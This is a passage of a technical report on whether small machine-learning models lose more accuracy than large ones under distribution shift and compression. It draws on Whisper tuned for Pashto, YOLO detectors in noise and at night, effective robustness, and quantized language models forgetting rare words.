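Training shrank the gap between the smallest and largest model from 61 points to less than 4. The comparison slightly favours Base, because only Base was trained with augmentation (added noise and speed changes). In a matched test, augmentation lowered Base's WER by 7.3 points, so the larger models might also have improved with augmentation. Even so, Small looks like a sensible choice for a device with little memory.

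Training first on Urdu, a neighbouring language, did not help with Pashto. With an older set of recordings, Base had an error rate of 21.2% when trained directly on Pashto and 65.8% when training started from an Urdu version of the model. The Urdu version may have been poor to begin with, since nobody had published its error rate, and it was trained on Pashto with a much lower learning rate.

The tuned models may make more errors on other recordings. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports a word error rate (WER) of 13.4% for a version of Whisper Base on recordings from the same collection as its training data. When Rahman tested that model, its WER was 35% on a later release of the collection and 59% on recordings from another source. Rahman had also published an error rate of 13.96% for a different Pashto model, but that appears to be its character error rate. Its WER was 35.4%.

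Most volunteers did not record which dialect they speak, so these figures cannot show whether a model does better in Kandahar or Peshawar. They also come only from people reading aloud. Rahman notes that error rates in comparable languages are 30% to 80% higher for spontaneous speech. An increase of that size would raise 35.4% to between 46% and 64%, so a translation model would receive about one error for every two words the villager said.

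## Whether small models lose more than large ones

Small models have usually done worse than large ones under shift, including on noisy images and in Bengali translation. "Worse" could mean that they scored lower under shift, lost a larger share of their clean scores, or scored lower than expected from their clean scores. The score under shift is the best guide to which model to buy, and the share lost helps a buyer who has only the supplier's clean score estimate the score in the field. Only the comparison with the expected score can show whether small models have a particular weakness under shift, beyond being less accurate everywhere.

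### Effective robustness

The standard way to calculate an expected score comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They compared the accuracy of 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, on the usual test images and on images from other sources. One of the new test sets came from repeating the original collection procedure as closely as possible. People do about equally well on the original set and this new one, but all 78 ordinary classifiers did worse on the new one. A plot of those classifiers' new scores against their original scores was almost exactly a line, so the original score alone could predict the new one.

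Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below that line:

ρ = shifted score − β(clean score)

Here β(clean score) is the shifted score that the line gives for a model with that clean score. Suppose the line is

shifted score = 1.2 × clean score − 25

| Clean score | Shifted score | Points lost | Relative drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23 | 17 | 42.5% | 0 |
| 55 | 41 | 14 | 25% | 0 |

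The weaker model loses a much larger share of its score, yet neither model is off the line. On this line the relative drop is always 25 / clean score − 0.2, which shrinks as the clean score rises. If the weaker model is also the smaller one, its 42.5% drop is no evidence that small size makes it fragile, because a large model with a clean score of 40 would lose just as much. If the small model had scored 18 instead of 23, its effective robustness would be −5, and it would have a weakness that its clean score does not explain. (Researchers fit the line after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, so in ordinary percentages it bends slightly.)

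High effective robustness is not a reason to buy a model, because such a model can still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary one. Taori and colleagues took classifiers hardened against deliberate attacks and tested them on small changes between video frames. The classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the hardened versions of one common network scored 8.5 points lower on the changed frames than the ordinary version.

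*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 models and to shifts closer to military ones, such as satellite images from later years. Changing the models' size, length of training or amount of training data moved them along the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data. On these shifts, small models lost more accuracy because they were less accurate to begin with.

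The line is only an empirical regularity that sometimes fails. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on the new one. The relationship was also weak for Gaussian noise, the kind of damage on which small and large detectors differ most clearly.

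### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families. The image rows give relative drops, and the last row gives points lost on COMET, the translation metric.

| Condition | Smaller model | Loss | Larger model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium noise | YOLO12 nano | 59% | YOLO12 medium | 32% |
| Night | YOLOv8 nano | 58% | YOLOv8 medium | 53% |
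| Medium blur | YOLO12 nano | 13% | YOLO12 medium | 12% |
| 2-bit weights, English to Bengali | Qwen3-1.7B | 19.3 points | Qwen3-32B | 5.3 points |

These figures show no general penalty for small size. The gap between small and large models is wide in noise, narrow at night and almost absent in blur. The Bengali gap is also wide, but it measures the effect of compressing the model rather than a change in its inputs, because the sentences were the same before and after quantization.

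The night comparison is fairer than most because Mahin and colleagues trained both versions of YOLOv8 on the same images, at the same input width of 768 pixels and for the same number of passes. But the gap is only 5 percentage points and depends heavily on 79 buses and trucks, so it may be due to chance.

The other detectors show how much a model's design can matter. Faster R-CNN scored lower than YOLOv8 nano in clear weather (56 against 60) but higher at night (28 against 25). DETR is also far larger than YOLOv8 nano and had the largest night loss of all five detectors, but it used its own default image size, so resolution may have contributed.

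In noise, the five YOLO12 detectors lie within about 3 points of a straight line with a slope of 1.6. That alone cannot settle whether size matters, because clean score and size rise together in this family. The 8-bit versions help, because quantization lowered the clean scores of the larger models to near those of smaller ones. These pairs come from the scores that Karimov and colleagues published:

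| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP in medium noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, 32-bit | 40.5 | 16.5 |
| Small, 8-bit | 41.1 | 21.5 |
| Small, 32-bit | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| Medium, 8-bit | 48.5 | 31.0 |

Based on the clean scores, the larger detector should lead by about 1 point in the first pair and 1.5 in the second. It led by 5.0 and 5.8 points, even though 8-bit numbers tend to make a detector more sensitive to noise. This is the best evidence here that very small detectors have a weakness that their clean scores don't predict.

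The effect seems limited to heavy noise and the smallest models. In low noise, the detectors in the first pair scored within a point of each other. In medium noise, the 8-bit extra-large detector scored slightly lower than the 32-bit medium one, although their scores without noise were almost equal.

A better experiment would use the same design, training set and input size for both models. Researchers would stop training the larger model early, when its score on clean images matched the smaller one's, and then test both in snow, smoke and darkness. Any gap would be due to size or to the shorter training, and repeating the test with several stopping points would help separate the two.

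### Capacity, training data and resolution

The simplest explanation for a weakness in small models is that they have less spare capacity. A network with more parameters can learn several ways to recognise a truck, so it can still use the wheels when noise hides the edge of the cargo bed. This explanation fits the results in heavy noise. It also fits the blur results if blur removes detail that no model can recover.

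If a small model catches up with larger ones after retraining on data from the new condition, it had enough capacity but lacked examples. This roughly happened with Pashto, where tuning almost closed the gap between the smallest and largest Whisper models.

Less varied training is a better-supported cause of poor robustness, but small models need not be trained on less varied data. In tests by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more diverse data was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains were small. Three of the best models scored 1.1 to 2.1 points above the accuracy predicted from their standard test results. Quantity alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy.

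A small model from a drone company may have been trained on a few thousand images, and a large one from a technology company on billions. A buyer who compares the two may mistake an effect of training data for an effect of size. The YOLO12 detectors belong to one family trained on the same kind of photographs, so training variety cannot explain the gap between them under noise.

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model brittle, and developers have more reason to specialise a small model than a large one. Niżeniec and colleagues compared detectors trained on workshop tools with detectors trained on everyday photographs. The tool detectors handled blur better but changes in overall lighting worse. Specialising seems to have changed which conditions the detectors handled badly, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the images also differed and the tool detectors had trained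 on artificially blurred pictures. The comparison also does not show that specialising harms small models more than large ones.

The effect of input resolution is easy to mistake for the effect of model size. Halving the width and height of an image cuts the computing to about a quarter, so developers often give small models small images as well. A truck 40 pixels long in a 1920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to 13 pixels at an input width of 640 and to 7 at 320. If a test compares a small model at 320 pixels with a large one at 1280, a buyer can't tell which difference mattered unless both models are also run at the other resolution.

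### Rare cases lost in compression

Compression may also erase what a model learned from rare examples. Hooker and colleagues studied this in image classifiers, beginning with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Their pruned and quantized classifiers kept roughly the same overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small, under-represented group of images, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026).

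A plausible reason is that common examples shape many weights strongly, while rare ones make only small adjustments. Suppose a weight would be 0.30 without a few training pictures of a rare vehicle and 0.33 with them. If quantization stores weights in steps of 0.10, both values round to 0.30 and the adjustment is lost.

Singh and colleagues, at a defence institute in India, looked for the same pattern in language models. They tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, using the compressed files that people download to run on their own computers. The smallest files use about 2.6 bits per weight. For each of 429 rare English words, they asked each model to use the word in sentences and, separately, to define it. The table shows the share of words that models from four families defined correctly.

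| Model | Uncompressed | At about 2.6 bits | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 29% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 87% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 32% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89% | 77% | 14% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 84% | 48% | 44% |
| Granite-4.0-H-3B | 90% | 82% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 89% | 81% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89% | 87% | 2% |

Lower starting scores cannot explain these losses. Before compression, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 3 points below the 7-billion-parameter version, but afterward it scored 58 points below. Small models can therefore do much worse after compression than their original scores suggest.

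Losses depended on word rarity as well as model size. All eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost more on rare words than on common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, lost 44% of its correct definitions of rare words and 12% of its correct definitions of common ones.

The failure is hard for a user to notice. The compressed Granite model still included the requested word about as often as before, but it wrote sentences such as "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A military summariser might similarly repeat the name of an unusual weapon correctly but describe the weapon wrongly.

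Larger models did not always lose less. At the lowest setting, three models with 3.1 to 3.8 billion parameters became unusable, and another with 3.8 billion lost 43% of its definitions. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 20%, far less than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The same Llama model lost 61% in one company's compressed file and 44% in another's. The amount of training each size had received could not be determined, so differences in training may explain some apparent effects of size. At the usual 4-bit setting, models with at least a billion parameters showed no significant loss.

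Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor guide to how many definitions a model lost. It worsened by 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B and 45% in Qwen2.5-7B, but Granite lost 44% of its definitions and Qwen lost 4%.

Compression does not always damage rare knowledge most. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues in which compressed models with 8 or 9 billion parameters lost more accuracy on questions about famous people and things than on questions about obscure ones. Loss of rare cases is a good explanation for the decline of small models quantized below 4 bits, but it cannot explain why the nano version of YOLO12 lost 59% of its score in noise at full precision.

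### Evidence that compression hurts larger models more

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that compression which barely harms a small language model can significantly harm a large one. They gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", which a model can get from the names earlier in the sentence.

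Certain attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw on earlier words, are mostly responsible for this. The researchers switched off the most important of them in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six had trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data could not affect the comparison. They then measured how much higher "Mary" still scored than "John" in the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

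Each comparison used the same damage, which would have reduced the lead by 0.5 if the rest of the network had not reacted. In the smallest model, the other parts compensated for slightly more than the full loss. In the largest, the lead fell by about 0.38.

Part of the reason is that these models also contain heads that suppress the answer. When the signal for "Mary" weakens, those heads suppress it less, which offsets some of the damage. Their suppression equaled 25% of the lead in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to remove. Other heads also compensated, but their combined effect made up less of the loss in larger models.

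Quantizing the important heads to 4 bits gave a similar result. About 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest, although the share did not rise steadily across the sizes in between. In a second family, OPT, it rose from 41% to 98%. Pruning half of the heads at random showed no steady trend between model size and the amount of repair.

This experiment concerns damage from compression, not small size. It doesn't test distribution shift either, because every prompt was an ordinary sentence from a template. The researchers chose how many heads to quantize in each model so that the damage would be about the same across models, whereas a developer would keep the number of bits the same. Two of the mid-sized models never reached that level of damage, even with 40 and 170 heads quantized.

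The total damage depends on the initial damage and the share of it that the model does not repair. Suppose 4-bit weights do 2.0 units of damage to a small model, which repairs 60% of it, and 0.5 units to a large one, which repairs 10%. The small model is left with 0.8 units of damage and the large one with 0.45. Gupta and colleagues can therefore be right about repair even if large models lose less overall, as most of the other evidence suggests.

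The measured harm was also modest. A fall of 0.38 is about 9% of the 12-billion-parameter model's original lead of 4.3, so the model would usually still answer "Mary". A compression setting that worked on a small model needs a new test before a developer uses it on a larger one, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title.

### Compressed models on unfamiliar inputs and languages

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation more broadly, and includes a test of six sizes of Qwen3 on school-level arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage solved. GPTQ and AWQ are two methods of 4-bit quantization, and the last column is for models with half their weights pruned.

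| Parameters | Uncompressed | GPTQ | AWQ | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41 | 34 | 30 | 5 |
| 1.7 billion | 69 | 50 | 68 | 12 |
| 4 billion | 85 | 81 | 85 | 58 |
| 8 billion | 88 | 87 | 85 | 63 |
| 14 billion | 89 | 87 | 87 | 79 |
| 32 billion | 72 | 65 | 56 | 73 |

Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones generally kept more of their scores after compression, especially after pruning. The 32-billion model lost 22% with AWQ, but it had scored below the 4-billion model even before compression. This suggests a problem with its test, such as answers in an unexpected format, so the loss is weak support for Gupta and colleagues. A 70-billion model from DeepSeek lost less than 1% at 4 bits.

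For inputs outside the usual benchmarks, von Rad and colleagues used requests that call for an outside tool, product reviews and synthetic medical cases. They tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and combined the results into one score:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 77 | 69 |
| 4-bit quantization | 74 | 69–72 |
| Half the weights pruned | 59–69 | 63–66 |
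| Distilled to about 4 billion parameters | 50–55 | 71 |

Quantization to 4 bits caused little or no loss on unfamiliar inputs. Pruning and distillation hurt Llama much more than Qwen, although the two distilled models were made with different methods. A buyer could miss such a loss by looking only at ordinary knowledge questions, where one distilled Llama kept 95% of its performance even though its score on the tool requests fell from 68 to 19.

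Of 17 compressed models, those that kept more of their ordinary performance generally kept more of their robustness. This resembles the linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy in image classifiers. But the test on unfamiliar inputs covered only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and their compressed versions, so it cannot show whether small models lose more than large ones. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the inputs were, since they included product reviews, which are common on the web.

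Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss for low-resource languages. With AWQ, Llama kept 96% of its score in languages such as French and Chinese, and 99% in a group that included Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The large losses in Bengali translation occurred at 2 bits, so they don't contradict this finding.

These questions had four options, like the Kannada ones, so correct guesses hide some of the damage from pruning. One pruned version of Llama fell from 60% to 45% in the high-resource languages and from 47% to 32% in the low-resource ones. It kept 75% and 67% of its scores by the paper's measure, but only 57% and 30% after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing. So pruning probably hurt the low-resource languages more, even though 4-bit quantization did not. The low-resource group included Korean and Indonesian, which have plenty of text online, so the loss could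 be larger in a language with little text.

### When a small tuned model beats a larger general one

Tuning often matters more than size when field conditions resemble the tuning data. In the Singapore air force's test, a small Whisper model tuned on local radio easily beat a much larger untuned one, and a tuned 9-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o at translating Arabic dialects. Because these comparisons change both size and tuning, they show that tuning helps but provide little evidence of how much smaller size hurts performance.

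When a small and a large model are tuned the same way, the larger one often does only slightly better on familiar data. The gap can widen when conditions change, as it did for the Western-tuned Whisper models on Southeast Asian speech.

The choice therefore depends on how often the model will be used in conditions outside its tuning data. Suppose a small detector tuned on winter woodland finds 60% of vehicles there and 25% elsewhere, while a larger general detector finds 45% in both. The small one finds more vehicles if fewer than 43% of them are outside winter woodland. A unit that will stay on one wooded stretch of front for the winter should use the small detector. One that may move south in spring should first test both on footage from there and find out how quickly it could retrain the small one.
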